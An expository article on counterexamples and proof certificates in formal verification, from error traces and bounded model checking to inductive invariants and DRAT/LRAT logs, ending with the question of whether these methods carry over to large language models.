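# Counterexamples and Proof Certificates in Formal Verification, and Whether They Can Carry Over to Large Language Models

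## What a verifier is asked and what it answers

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to determine whether a system, usually a computer program or an electronic circuit, has an exactly stated property. A *verifier* is a program that does this automatically. Given a description of the system and the property, it answers YES if the property holds in every case, NO if it fails in at least one, and UNKNOWN if it can't establish either. The best verifiers also provide evidence. A NO comes with a *counterexample*, a concrete input or run on which the property fails. A YES comes with a *certificate*, which is data that a *checker*, a small program much simpler than the verifier, can use to confirm that no violation exists. Verifiers are large programs with bugs, so it helps a good deal if the user has to trust only the checker.

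In the 1960s and 1970s, verification mostly meant writing proofs by hand. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in *Model Checking* that this worked for small programs, but that proofs for large ones were too hard to construct. They instead developed a way to search automatically through everything a system can do, for which they shared the 2007 Turing Award.

### Systems, runs and specifications

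Before any search can start, the system has to be represented as a mathematical object, usually a set of states with steps between them. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) defines a *state* as an assignment of values to variables and a *step* as a pair of states, the one before and the one after. A *run* of the system is a sequence of states that begins in a permitted starting state and moves only by steps the system can take. By convention, runs are infinite. If a program stops, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) repeats its last state forever. This allows one definition to cover both a sorting program, which should halt, and an operating system, which should not.

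One simple system is a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step, modulo 8, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by 8. After 6 it therefore returns to 0. Three bits are enough to store its value, which gives eight possible states, the numbers 0 to 7. The counter has exactly one run, which repeats 0, 2, 4, 6 forever. Most interesting systems have many runs, because the next step depends on a user's input or on which of several processes moves first.

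A *specification* is the property to be checked, written in a language with an exact meaning. Alpern and Schneider treat a property as nothing more than a set of infinite sequences of states, and a system has the property when all of its runs belong to the set. Nobody writes such a set out, of course. Clarke and colleagues describe the standard notation, temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few operators for time, among them G for "always" and F for "at some point". Here are three specifications for the counter, with *x* for its value and ¬ for "not":

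| Specification | In temporal logic | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never equals 5 | G ¬(*x* = 5) | YES | Only 0, 2, 4 and 6 occur |
| It never equals 6 | G ¬(*x* = 6) | NO | It equals 6 after three steps |
| It eventually reaches 7 | F (*x* = 7) | NO | It goes round 0, 2, 4, 6 forever |

A YES covers only the stated property. A broken counter that stays at 0 forever also never equals 5, so a verifier would rightly answer YES for it. Checking that the counter works requires stating more properties, and it is hard in general to know how many are enough. Sifakis, in his part of the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, notes that there is no consensus on what makes a set of requirements complete or on how to achieve completeness.

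He raises a second difficulty. The verifier examines a description of the system, so its answer holds for the real system only if the description is faithful. A faithful description is fairly easy to get for circuits, since engineers can generate an exact finite model from the design files. For software, someone must first define what every construct of the programming language means, which may take some work for languages such as C or Java.

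### Safety and liveness

"It never equals 6" and "it eventually reaches 7" both fail for the counter, but in different ways. The distinction goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), where a *safety* property states that something will not happen and a *liveness* property states that something must happen. In Lamport's main example of safety, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size while another takes them out. The producer must never put a message into a full buffer, and the consumer must never take one from an empty buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program terminates when given correct input.

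Alpern and Schneider made the two notions exact. Take any infinite sequence of states σ, and write σᵢ for its first *i* states.

- *P* is a safety property if, whenever σ violates *P*, there is some *i* such that every continuation of σᵢ violates *P* too. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can repair it.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies *P*. However long one has waited, it is never too late for the good thing.

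The four states 0, 2, 4, 6 refute "it never equals 6", whatever comes next. No finite stretch of the run is enough to refute "it eventually reaches 7", because the definition covers all sequences of states, including those this counter cannot produce, and in some of them a 7 comes later. Refuting this claim takes either the whole infinite run or an argument about the system. Here the argument is that 0 comes back at the fifth state and each value depends only on the one before it, so the counter repeats the same four values forever. A NO to a liveness property therefore needs a different sort of evidence from a NO to a safety property.

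Many properties are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. "The counter stays even until it reaches 6" requires that no odd value appear before the first 6, which is safety, and that a 6 eventually appear, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. This is useful because the two kinds are proved differently. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that every step preserves, while a liveness proof needs some measure of progress that cannot keep decreasing forever.

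Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. For example, "the counter reaches 7 within ten steps" is a safety property because if the counter is not 7 in the starting state or any of the next ten, nothing that happens later can make the property true.

### What the answers promise

A verifier is *sound* if every YES it gives is true, and *complete* if it eventually answers YES whenever the property holds. Neither is enough alone, because a program that answers UNKNOWN to everything is sound and a program that answers YES to everything is complete. Completeness also sets no time limit, so a complete verifier may take longer than anyone is prepared to wait. For some classes of system, no algorithm can always halt with the right answer, so a sound verifier must sometimes answer UNKNOWN or run forever.

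In practice UNKNOWN is an ordinary result. The course slides of UNSW's *COMP6131 Software Security Analysis* (2026) use it for every case in which the tool cannot decide the problem, crashes, or runs out of time or memory. The slides describe the rules of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, whose scoring is a fair guide to how serious the field considers each kind of mistake. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives 2 points for a correct YES and 1 for a correct NO, and in most categories the points also depend on a separate program confirming the attached evidence. A false alarm, meaning a NO where the property holds, loses 16 points, and a wrong YES loses 32, so one false proof cancels sixteen correct ones. UNKNOWN scores 0 in the 2024 rules, which Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation*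 sets out. It is sensible to penalize a wrong YES more heavily, because a false alarm wastes an engineer's time, whereas a false proof lets a faulty program pass as correct.

A verifier can do well under these rules without answering NO. The 2026 edition had 36,402 tasks in the C programming language and allowed 15 minutes of processor time for each attempt. One entrant, Goblint, earned its entire overall score of 22,673 from YES answers. CPAchecker earned less from YES answers, 20,589, but finished with a higher overall score because it also finds violations.

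Many verifiers pass the hard part of their work to a *satisfiability solver*, a program that takes a logical formula and looks for values of the variables that make it true. The solver's answers are easy to misread because the formula describes a violation of the specification. For the counter, it might state that the value starts at 0, that each step adds 2 modulo 8, and that after three steps the value is 6. Such values exist, so the solver reports "satisfiable", which means NO for the specification "it never equals 6". Clarke and colleagues explain that the satisfying values are the counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" means that no violation of the described kind exists. This amounts to a YES if the formula covers every possible violation, but if it covers only runs up to a certain length, longer runs could still violate the specification.

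### How this differs from testing

Testing establishes nothing about the cases it leaves out. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) illustrates this with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers, part of a computer installed at Edsger Dijkstra's university. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The multiplier would perform a negligible fraction of them during its working life, but users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

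*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the remark is too strong if taken literally, because trying every possible input is a proof when there are few enough of them. Watching the counter go from 0 back to 0 would also be a proof, but only if we know that the displayed value is the counter's entire state. If the counter were in a sealed box, it might contain a hidden register that makes it jump to 5 at the millionth step, and watching the first 999,999 steps would not reveal it.

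Dijkstra concluded that no one can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to take its internal structure into account. Verifiers do this, which is why they can cover far more cases than any machine could try one at a time. Ten processes with ten states each already have up to 10¹⁰ joint states. According to a 2009 account by Clarke and colleagues, searching states individually was adequate for systems of about a million states. By then, methods that exploit regularities in a circuit or protocol to treat huge sets of states at once had gone beyond 10¹²⁰ states.

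### Language models

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and produces *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations that uses numerical *weights*, possibly many billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they ordinarily stay fixed while the model answers a user. Nearly all of today's large models use a network design called the *transformer*, which combines information across the positions of a text by an operation called attention.

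Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ into probabilities, giving token *i* the probability

exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + … + exp(*x*ₙ)).

The program picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, and appends it to the text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the network can take into account at once.

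In the terms used for the counter, a state is the text so far, a step adds one token, and a run is one complete response to one prompt. Because responses have a length limit, most requirements one would want to place on them are safety properties. Anyone who holds the model's weights can also inspect its computation. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that a network follows a precise sequence of instructions, even though nobody wrote it as a program, and is in principle open to formal verification.

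The first difficulty is writing the specification. Bollig gives the example of an image classifier that should tell dogs from cats. Verifying it would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. Some properties can be stated exactly, such as that a small change to an image should not change its label. "The response is harmless" seems closer to "the picture shows a dog", which is hard to define mathematically.

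The next obstacle is the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of a thousand tokens, far too many to check unless the weights, like circuits, contain regularities that a verifier can exploit. Sampling adds a complication that the counter did not have. The exponential function is always positive, so softmax gives every token a probability above zero, and plain sampling can produce any response. The verifier then answers NO to the specification "the model never produces this sentence" for almost any sentence, which is correct but useless. One can change the sampling rule, for instance by always taking the most probable token, or ask how probable a violation is instead of whether one can occur.

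The question is whether a verifier can give the same kind of answer about a language model as it gives about the counter. It would have to answer YES or NO to whether an exactly stated property holds for all the prompts and responses the property covers, and provide evidence that a small independent program can check.

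## Counterexamples as evidence that a property fails

A claim about every run is false if one run violates it, so the evidence that a property fails is usually a single run. For "the counter never equals 6", that evidence is the *error trace* 0, 2, 4, 6, a sequence of states that ends in a violation. Anyone can replay an error trace to check that it starts in a permitted starting state, that the system can take each step, and that the last state violates the property. For the counter, this means checking the starting value, doing three additions and comparing the final value with 6.

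The work of checking a trace depends on its length and hardly at all on the size of the system. A trace of fifty steps through a circuit with 10¹²⁰ states needs about fifty checks, even if the verifier took days to find it. A trace that replays correctly is a violation even if the verifier that found it has bugs. If the system takes inputs, the trace has to record them so that the replay can use them. For a neural network, the counterexample is an input, and the replay consists of running the network on it.

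A trace is useful even when the description of the system is slightly inaccurate, because engineers can try it on the real system to see whether the property fails there too. For this reason, Winter and Zimmermann (2024), in *Tracy, Traces, and Transducers*, regard the automatic generation of counterexamples as the real selling point of model checking.

### Searching for a trace

One of the first model checkers originally reported only whether a specification held. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986), describe an algorithm that breaks a specification into its parts and labels every state with the parts that are true there, starting with the smallest. Its running time is proportional to the length of the specification multiplied by the size of the state graph. The label on the starting state gives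 the answer, but it doesn't show a run that violates the specification. Their program had been working since January 1982, and they mention a "counterexample facility" as a recent addition that was quite useful for debugging. When a formula is false, this facility looks for a path that demonstrates it.

*Breadth-first search* finds a shortest trace. The verifier collects the starting states, then every new state one step away, then every new state two steps away, and so on, recording which state each new one came from. On the counter, it reaches 0, then 2, then 4, then 6. Following the records back from 6 through 4 and 2 to 0 gives the trace in reverse. No shorter trace exists, because the search would have reached 6 earlier. For the property "it never equals 5", the search finds only 0 after 6, so it has no new states to explore and stops with YES.

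Recovering a path is harder for verifiers that handle huge sets of states at once, since they don't record where each state came from. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues explain in *Efficient Generation of Counterexamples and Witnesses in Symbolic Model Checking* (1995) how SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon University, does it. SMV searches backwards from the target and saves the set of states it has found at each stage. For target state 6, the saved sets are {6}, {4, 6}, {2, 4, 6} and {0, 2, 4, 6}, which contain the states that can reach 6 in at most zero, one, two and three steps. SMV then starts at state 0, which is in the last set, and repeatedly moves to a successor in the preceding set, which gives the path 0, 2, 4, 6.

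### Runs that loop

No finite part of a run can refute "it eventually reaches 7", so the evidence has to describe an infinite run. A finite path followed by a loop can do this. For the counter, the run goes through 0, 2, 4 and 6, then back to 0. A checker replays the four steps and confirms that none of the states is 7 and that the last step returns to an earlier state, so the loop can repeat forever.

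In a finite system, a counterexample of this shape exists whenever some run misses the target forever. Such a run can visit only finitely many states, so it must revisit one of them. Repeating the steps between the two visits gives a looping run that also misses the target.

Sometimes the loop in a counterexample is a run that nobody thinks matters. Clarke and colleagues checked a 251-state model of the alternating bit protocol, which resends a message over an unreliable channel until an acknowledgement arrives. The checker returned NO for the requirement that every message is eventually received, because the channel could keep losing or garbling the same message forever. Nothing was wrong with the protocol. Clarke and colleagues added a *fairness constraint*, which limits the check to runs where a given condition holds infinitely often, and the checker then returned YES.

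Fairness constraints also make it hard to find a short counterexample, because the loop must satisfy each constraint at least once. Suppose a graph has *n* states, each with its own constraint. The loop must then visit every state, so it can have length *n* only if it visits each one exactly once. Deciding whether such a loop exists is NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. Clarke and colleagues use this to prove that finding the shortest counterexample under fairness constraints is also NP-complete. SMV instead looks for a reasonably short one by going to the nearest constraint, then to the nearest of those remaining, and finally trying to close the loop.

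### Bounded model checking

A verifier can also leave the search to a satisfiability solver. In 1999 Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced *bounded model checking*, which writes all runs of *k* steps as one formula:

start(*s*₀) ∧ step(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ step(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (bad(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(*s*ₖ)).

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and bad(*s*) means that state *s* violates the property. The formula is satisfiable exactly when a violation occurs within *k* steps.

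The solver works with single bits, so the counter's arithmetic has to become logic. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the bits worth 4, 2 and 1. Adding 2 leaves *c* alone, flips *b*, and flips *a* if *b* was 1. With a prime for the value after the step, and ⊕ for "exactly one of the two", this is

(*c*′ = *c*) ∧ (*b*′ = ¬*b*) ∧ (*a*′ = *a* ⊕ *b*).

To check the property "it never equals 6", the verifier tries *k* = 0, 1 and 2, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable" each time. At *k* = 3 the formula has four copies of the three bits, and the solver returns 000, 010, 100, 110, the binary for 0, 2, 4 and 6. Raising *k* one step at a time guarantees a shortest trace, which Biere and colleagues value because short traces are easier to understand.

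To find a loop, the formula also requires a step from *s*ₖ back to one of the states *s*₀, …, *s*ₖ. Biere and colleagues illustrate this with a three-bit shift register that should be empty after three shifts, but they deliberately feed in a 1 at the end instead of a 0. The property is that the register is eventually empty. At *k* = 2, the solver finds a run that violates it, in which the register starts at 111 and every shift produces 111 again.

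Much of the method's appeal was its speed. Biere and colleagues tested it on a circuit that gives users exclusive turns at a shared resource, after removing some fairness constraints so that a request could go unanswered forever. For 15 users, an improved version of SMV took 1,429 seconds to find the error, while two satisfiability solvers each took a second or less. *Bounded Model Checking* (Cimatti, 2003) reported that industry had received the method well and that it found many errors in systems too complex for competing techniques.

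Failing to find a counterexample this way proves little. With all the fairness constraints in place, Biere and colleagues could show only that the circuit had no counterexample with *k* = 5 or *k* = 10, because they didn't know how long a counterexample might be. For a property such as "it never equals 5", it is enough to search up to the system's *diameter*, the smallest number *d* such that any state reachable from another is reachable from it in at most *d* steps. The counter's diameter is 3, so "unsatisfiable" for *k* = 0 to 3 proves that it never equals 5. The diameter is hard to compute for large systems, and Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient procedure. The length of the longest run that never repeats a state is an easier bound to compute, but it is often much larger. If every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, but a run can visit all the states before repeating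 any.

### False alarms and refinement

When a system has too many states even for these methods, a verifier can group states and treat each group as one state. One group can step to another if any of its members can step to any member of the other. The result is a *relaxation*, a simpler description that covers everything the system can do and possibly more. A YES for the relaxation therefore holds for the system, but a NO may be a false alarm, because the violation may occur only in the extra behaviour.

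A verifier can check the property "the counter never equals 5" by dividing the counter's states into a low group, 0 to 3, and a high group, 4 to 7. The counter starts in the low group. Low can step to high because 2 leads to 4, and the high group contains 5, so the verifier finds the trace "low, high" and reports a possible violation. It then replays the trace on the real counter. The only starting state is 0, which leads to 2, which is still in the low group. The trace matches no real run, so the counterexample is *spurious*.

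In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this. The verifier follows the suspicious trace on the real system, tracking every real state that could match it so far. If a real run matches the whole trace, the verifier reports a real violation. Otherwise it finds the last group that a real run can reach by following the trace. Some states in this group can be reached this way but can't take the next step, while others can take the step but can't be reached this way. The verifier puts these two sets of states into different groups, which removes the spurious trace, and starts again.

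Splitting both of the counter's groups by parity gives {0, 2}, {1, 3}, {4, 6} and {5, 7}. Even groups lead only to even groups, so the counter never enters the group that contains 5, and the answer is YES. Separating only the state that the replay reached in each round would also end in YES, but only after 0, 2, 4 and 6 were each alone in a group, so the grouping would have saved nothing. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest new groups is NP-hard, and their tool uses a faster method that may create more groups than necessary.

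Loops can be spurious too. Clarke and colleagues describe a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow form one group called "go", the simplified light can stay on "go" forever, which seems to refute the claim that red always returns. The replay passes through green and yellow and then fails, because yellow leads only to red. In general, a replay can stop going round a suspicious loop once it has visited some group more times than the group has members, because it must then have repeated a real state, which means the real run also has a loop.

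For properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, the procedure always finishes on a finite system, because each split makes a group smaller. In the worst case every state ends up in its own group, but the procedure can stop long before that. Clarke and colleagues applied it to part of a Fujitsu multimedia processor, a design with about 10,000 lines of description and about 500 one-bit memory elements. Two leading model checkers had failed on the design. The new tool needed three refinements and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

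### Properties that no single run refutes

Some requirements compare runs with one another. Suppose the counter reads a secret switch at its first step, and from then on adds 4 instead of 2 if the switch is on. The requirement is that someone watching the value learns nothing about the switch. Neither the run 0, 2, 4, 6 nor the run 0, 4, 0, 4 violates the requirement by itself, but together they show that it fails, because the value after one step reveals whether the switch is on.

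*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs. One of its main examples is *noninterference*, the security policy that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance can observe. When two runs are enough to refute a requirement, checking them still takes little computation, because the checker replays both and compares them. A verifier can find the pair by joining two copies of the system into one larger system, so that a single run of the larger system contains a run of each copy. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) describes MCHyper, a model checker for circuits that works this way and returns the set of runs that together violate the formula.

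A pair of runs isn't always enough to show that a property fails. Clarkson and Schneider also consider a requirement that the mean response time over all runs be below one second. However slow the runs in a proposed counterexample are, other runs might be fast enough to bring the mean below the limit. Another of their policies requires that, for any two runs, a third must exist that combines the secret inputs of the first with the public events of the second. A pair of runs violates this policy if no such third run exists. Replaying the pair confirms that both runs are possible, but the absence of a third run is a claim about all runs, so it needs the kind of evidence that supports a YES.

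The worst case comes from specifications of the form "some run stands in a given relation to every run". Refuting one requires answering each candidate run with another run that breaks the relation, so the counterexample is a function from runs to runs. Winter and Zimmermann proved that sometimes no program can compute this function. Their example can be described as a lamp that is off in the first state and may be on or off in every later state. The answering run must have the lamp on in its second state exactly if the lamp ever comes on in the candidate run. A suitable answer always exists, but a program has to choose the second state after reading only finitely many states of the candidate, and the lamp may have been off in all of them. Either choice could then be wrong, because the lamp may come on later or stay off forever. A verifier can still correctly answer NO, because specifications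 of this kind are decidable, but it cannot supply the counterexample as a program. Winter and Zimmermann also give an algorithm that determines whether a computable counterexample exists and constructs one if it does.

Other specifications need a tree-shaped counterexample. For the counter with the switch, consider "either every run avoids 6 or every run reaches 6". The run 0, 2, 4, 6 refutes the first half and the run 0, 4, 0, 4 refutes the second, so the counterexample is a tree that branches after the shared starting state. In *Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking* (2002), Clarke, Jha and colleagues showed that trees suffice for a large class of specifications about branching behaviour, and extended abstraction refinement to use them.

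### Counterexamples to claims about probability

A single run can refute "the machine never breaks down", but not "the machine breaks down with probability at most 0.5". Similarly, one bad response from a language model refutes the claim that it never gives one, but is weak evidence about whether it gives at most one in a million responses. Han and Katoen (2007), in *Counterexamples in probabilistic model checking*, developed algorithms for finding counterexamples to upper bounds on the probability of a violation. Each counterexample is a finite set of finite runs that all violate the property and whose total probability exceeds the bound.

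The checker again replays each run, this time multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and then adds the products for all the runs. If every run stops at its first violation, no run in the set is the beginning of another, so the sum counts nothing twice.

Finding the most probable violating run is a shortest-path problem. If each step of probability *p* has length −log *p*, adding lengths along a run corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest run is the most probable. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) obtains a smallest counterexample with algorithms that list violating runs in order of increasing length until their total probability is high enough. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) notes that probabilistic counterexamples need algorithms of their own,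 whereas ordinary ones are a by-product of model checking.

The sets can be very large. Suppose a machine works in rounds and breaks down in each round with probability 0.01. The runs that break down in rounds 1 to *n* have total probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so refuting the bound of 0.5 takes 69 runs, with 2,415 rounds in total. If the probability were 0.001 per round, it would take 693 runs. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) uses a similar system to question whether such a set can be a comprehensible explanation. It also notes that sometimes no finite set is enough. The machine eventually breaks down with probability 1, so the claim "it breaks down with probability less than 1" is false, but every finite set of runs has a total probability below 1.

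Evidence can also take more compact forms. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) groups similar runs and presents each group as one item with its combined probability. In one example, all the violating runs fall into two groups, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) describes another approach, which presents a critical part of the system instead of a list of runs. For the machine, this part is a single loop with an exit of probability 0.01. The checker then has to calculate the probability of a violation within that part. This is more work than replaying runs, but it can take the place of replaying an infinite number of them.

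### Causes and repairs

A counterexample shows that something is wrong, but not what. The trace 0, 2, 4, 6 would no longer occur if the counter started at 1, or if it added 4 instead of 2. Perhaps the counter is right and the specification should have allowed 6. The trace is equally consistent with all three fixes, so an engineer has to choose based on what the counter is for. In the real case of the alternating bit protocol, the right fix was to change the assumptions.

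A counterexample also gives no assurance about the repaired system. Suppose an engineer changes the counter so that it goes from 0 directly to 4. The old trace no longer replays, because 0 does not lead to 2, but the counter still reaches 6 through 0, 4, 6. Keeping old counterexamples as tests is sensible, since they would catch the same mistake if it came back. But the engineer has to run the verifier again on the new design to find out whether any violation remains, and if it returns YES, there is no trace to replay.

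## Certificates as evidence that a property holds

When a verifier answers YES without a certificate, the user learns only that it found no violation. A bug that makes it skip half the search could produce the same answer.

The PB'26 competition (2026) compares solvers that handle constraints such as "at least three of these ten switches are on". When a solver answers "satisfiable", a separate program confirms that the solver's values meet every constraint, and the organizers guarantee only these answers. When a solver answers "unsatisfiable", the organizers can check only that no other solver found a solution, so their results pages warn that the answer is not reliable.

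A certificate lets the checker test a YES answer as well. Its contents depend on the kind of property and on how the verifier works.

### Inductive invariants

For a safety property, the usual certificate is an *inductive invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that no violating state satisfies. Writing *I* for the condition and → for "implies", the checker has to confirm three statements:

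start(*s*) → *I*(*s*)

*I*(*s*) ∧ step(*s*, *s*′) → *I*(*s*′)

*I*(*s*) → ¬bad(*s*)

The first two statements imply that every state of every run satisfies *I*, because the starting state satisfies it and each step preserves it. The third implies that none of these states is a violation. The checker looks only at single states and single steps, so it never has to follow a run.

Here are two candidate certificates for the property "the counter never equals 5":

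| Check | "*x* is even" | "*x* is not 5" |
|---|---|---|
| True at the start | Yes, 0 is even | Yes, 0 is not 5 |
| Preserved by every step | Yes, adding 2 modulo 8 keeps an even number even | No, 3 leads to 5 |
| Excludes the violation | Yes, 5 is odd | Yes |

"*x* is even" passes all three checks, so it proves the property. In binary, it means the last bit *c* is 0. The step formula contains *c*′ = *c*, so the checker can ignore the other two bits. The same certificate would work for a 64-bit counter that adds 2, which has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states.

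"*x* is not 5" is true in every run of the counter, but it fails the second check. That check covers every state that satisfies the condition, including 3, which leads to 5, although the counter never reaches 3. One way to repair the condition is to exclude 3 as well. Then 1 must be excluded because it leads to 3, and 7 because it leads to 1. Only 5 leads to 7, and the condition already excludes 5, so the repair stops there. The remaining states are 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the repaired condition is "*x* is even".

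Every true safety property has an inductive invariant, because the set of all reachable states passes the three checks. Listing that set is infeasible for a circuit with 10¹²⁰ states, so the verifier has to find an inductive invariant with a short description. Most of the effort goes into this search. Each check is a single query to a satisfiability solver and involves at most two copies of the state, however long the runs are.

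*Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible version used by hardware verifiers. The certificate is a second circuit with a property of its own. Two checks establish that this property is true at the start and that every step preserves it. Three more establish that every run of the original circuit corresponds to a run of the second one, and that a violation in the original would also be a violation in the second. The second circuit may leave out parts of the original that don't matter to the property. Over 80% of the certificates in the 2024 competition were less than twice the size of the circuit they certified. The largest had more than 7 million gates for a circuit with fewer than 2,000, but checking it took 30% less time than finding it.

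### Ranking functions

An invariant cannot prove that the counter eventually reaches 6, because a broken counter that stays at 0 also preserves evenness. The certificate also needs a measure of progress called a *ranking function*, which assigns each state a natural number that decreases at every step until the run reaches its target. A natural number cannot decrease forever, so the run must reach the target.

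For the counter, (6 − *x*)/2 works as a ranking function. Its values are 3, 2, 1 and 0 when *x* is 0, 2, 4 and 6. The checker confirms that the value is a natural number in every even state before the target and that each step from such a state lowers it. This check requires the invariant "*x* is even", because at *x* = 7 the value would be −½. Proofs of liveness often combine an invariant with a ranking function.

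In a termination proof, the target is the end of the program. For example, Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor replaces the pair (*a*, *b*) with (*b*, *a* mod *b*) until the second number is 0. The remainder after division by *b* is always smaller than *b*, so the second number decreases at every step and is a ranking function. This argument proves termination for infinitely many inputs, even though no single limit on the number of steps holds for all of them.

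One natural number is sometimes not enough to prove that a loop ends. Suppose each round of a loop either lowers *y* by 1, or lowers *x* by 1 and lets the user set *y* to any natural number. When *x* is 1, nobody can say in advance how many rounds remain, because the user can still make *y* as large as they like. But the pair (*x*, *y*) always decreases in dictionary order, which compares the first numbers, and the second only if the first are equal. A pair of natural numbers can't decrease forever in this order, so the loop must end.

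### Refutation logs

In each of the three invariant checks, the solver looks for a state or step that breaks the rule and should report "unsatisfiable". Solvers are complicated programs too, so this answer needs evidence.

A solver usually works on a list of *clauses*, all of which must be true. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". *Resolution* derives a new clause from two old ones. It derives *A* ∨ *B* from *x* ∨ *A* and ¬*x* ∨ *B*, where *A* and *B* are the remaining parts of the two clauses. This is valid because *A* must be true if *x* is false, and *B* must be true if *x* is true. A series of such steps that ends in the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, proves that the original list has no solution.

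To check that the counter preserves evenness, the verifier searches for a step from an even value to an odd one. The relevant clauses are ¬*c* (the value is even now), *c* ∨ ¬*c*′ (half of the rule *c*′ = *c*), and *c*′ (the value is odd afterwards). Resolving the first two gives ¬*c*′, and resolving that with *c*′ gives the empty clause, so no such step exists.

Logs that record every resolution step are often huge. Solvers therefore usually list only the clauses they derive, and the checker confirms each one by *unit propagation*. It assumes that the new clause is false. Whenever some clause then has only one way left to be true, the checker fixes that value and continues until it finds a contradiction. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a paper on AI agents that build verified checkers, gives a small example with four clauses:

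1. *x* ∨ *y*
2. *x* ∨ ¬*y*
3. ¬*x* ∨ *y*
4. ¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*

The log has two entries. The first adds clause 5, which is just *x*. If *x* were false, clause 1 would force *y* to be true, and clause 2 would then be false. The second entry adds the empty clause. Clause 5 forces *x* to be true, clause 3 forces *y* to be true, and clause 4 is then false.

The DRAT format (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology) extends such logs by letting a solver delete clauses it no longer needs and add some clauses that don't follow from the others. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) give the rule for these additions in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. The solver can add a clause *C* that contains *x* if, for every clause *D* that contains ¬*x*, unit propagation can confirm the clause made of *C* and the rest of *D*.

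Adding such a clause may remove some solutions but never all of them. If a solution of the old clauses makes *C* false, switching *x* to true makes *C* true. The switch can only break clauses that contain ¬*x*. For each such clause *D*, the check has established that *C* or the rest of *D* was true before the switch. Since *C* was false, the rest of *D* was true, and it stays true after the switch. So if the enlarged list has no solution, the original had none either.

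This rule allows a solver to introduce abbreviations, such as a new variable *z* that stands for "*x* and *y*". These can make a refutation much shorter. The standard example is a formula stating that *n* + 1 pigeons fit into *n* holes with no two sharing. Every refutation of it that uses only resolution is exponentially long in *n*, but there are short refutations that use abbreviations.

A DRAT checker still has to search for the clauses that lead to a contradiction. The format LRAT removes this work by naming them in order. If *x* is variable 1 and *y* is variable 2, the log above becomes:

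```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line of an LRAT proof gives the new clause's number, its contents, a 0, the clauses to use as hints, and a final 0. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced the format and extended an existing DRAT checker to produce it. A large, fast program can therefore do the searching without having to be trusted, and a small one only has to follow the hints. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking LRAT logs has become faster than solving the formula with CaDiCaL, a widely used solver.

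### A proof of 200 terabytes

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if *a*² + *b*² = *c*², like 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to whoever could settle whether the natural numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a triple. Heule and colleagues proved that they cannot. The numbers 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but every division of 1 to 7,825 leaves a triple in at least one part.

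They used one variable for each number, true if the number is in the first part, and two clauses for each triple to prevent its members from all being in the same part. The two parts are interchangeable, so they could also require 2,520 to be in the first part. This requirement doesn't follow from the formula, but if the formula has a solution, it still has one after the requirement is added, and DRAT can express this step. They then split the problem into a million cases and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days.

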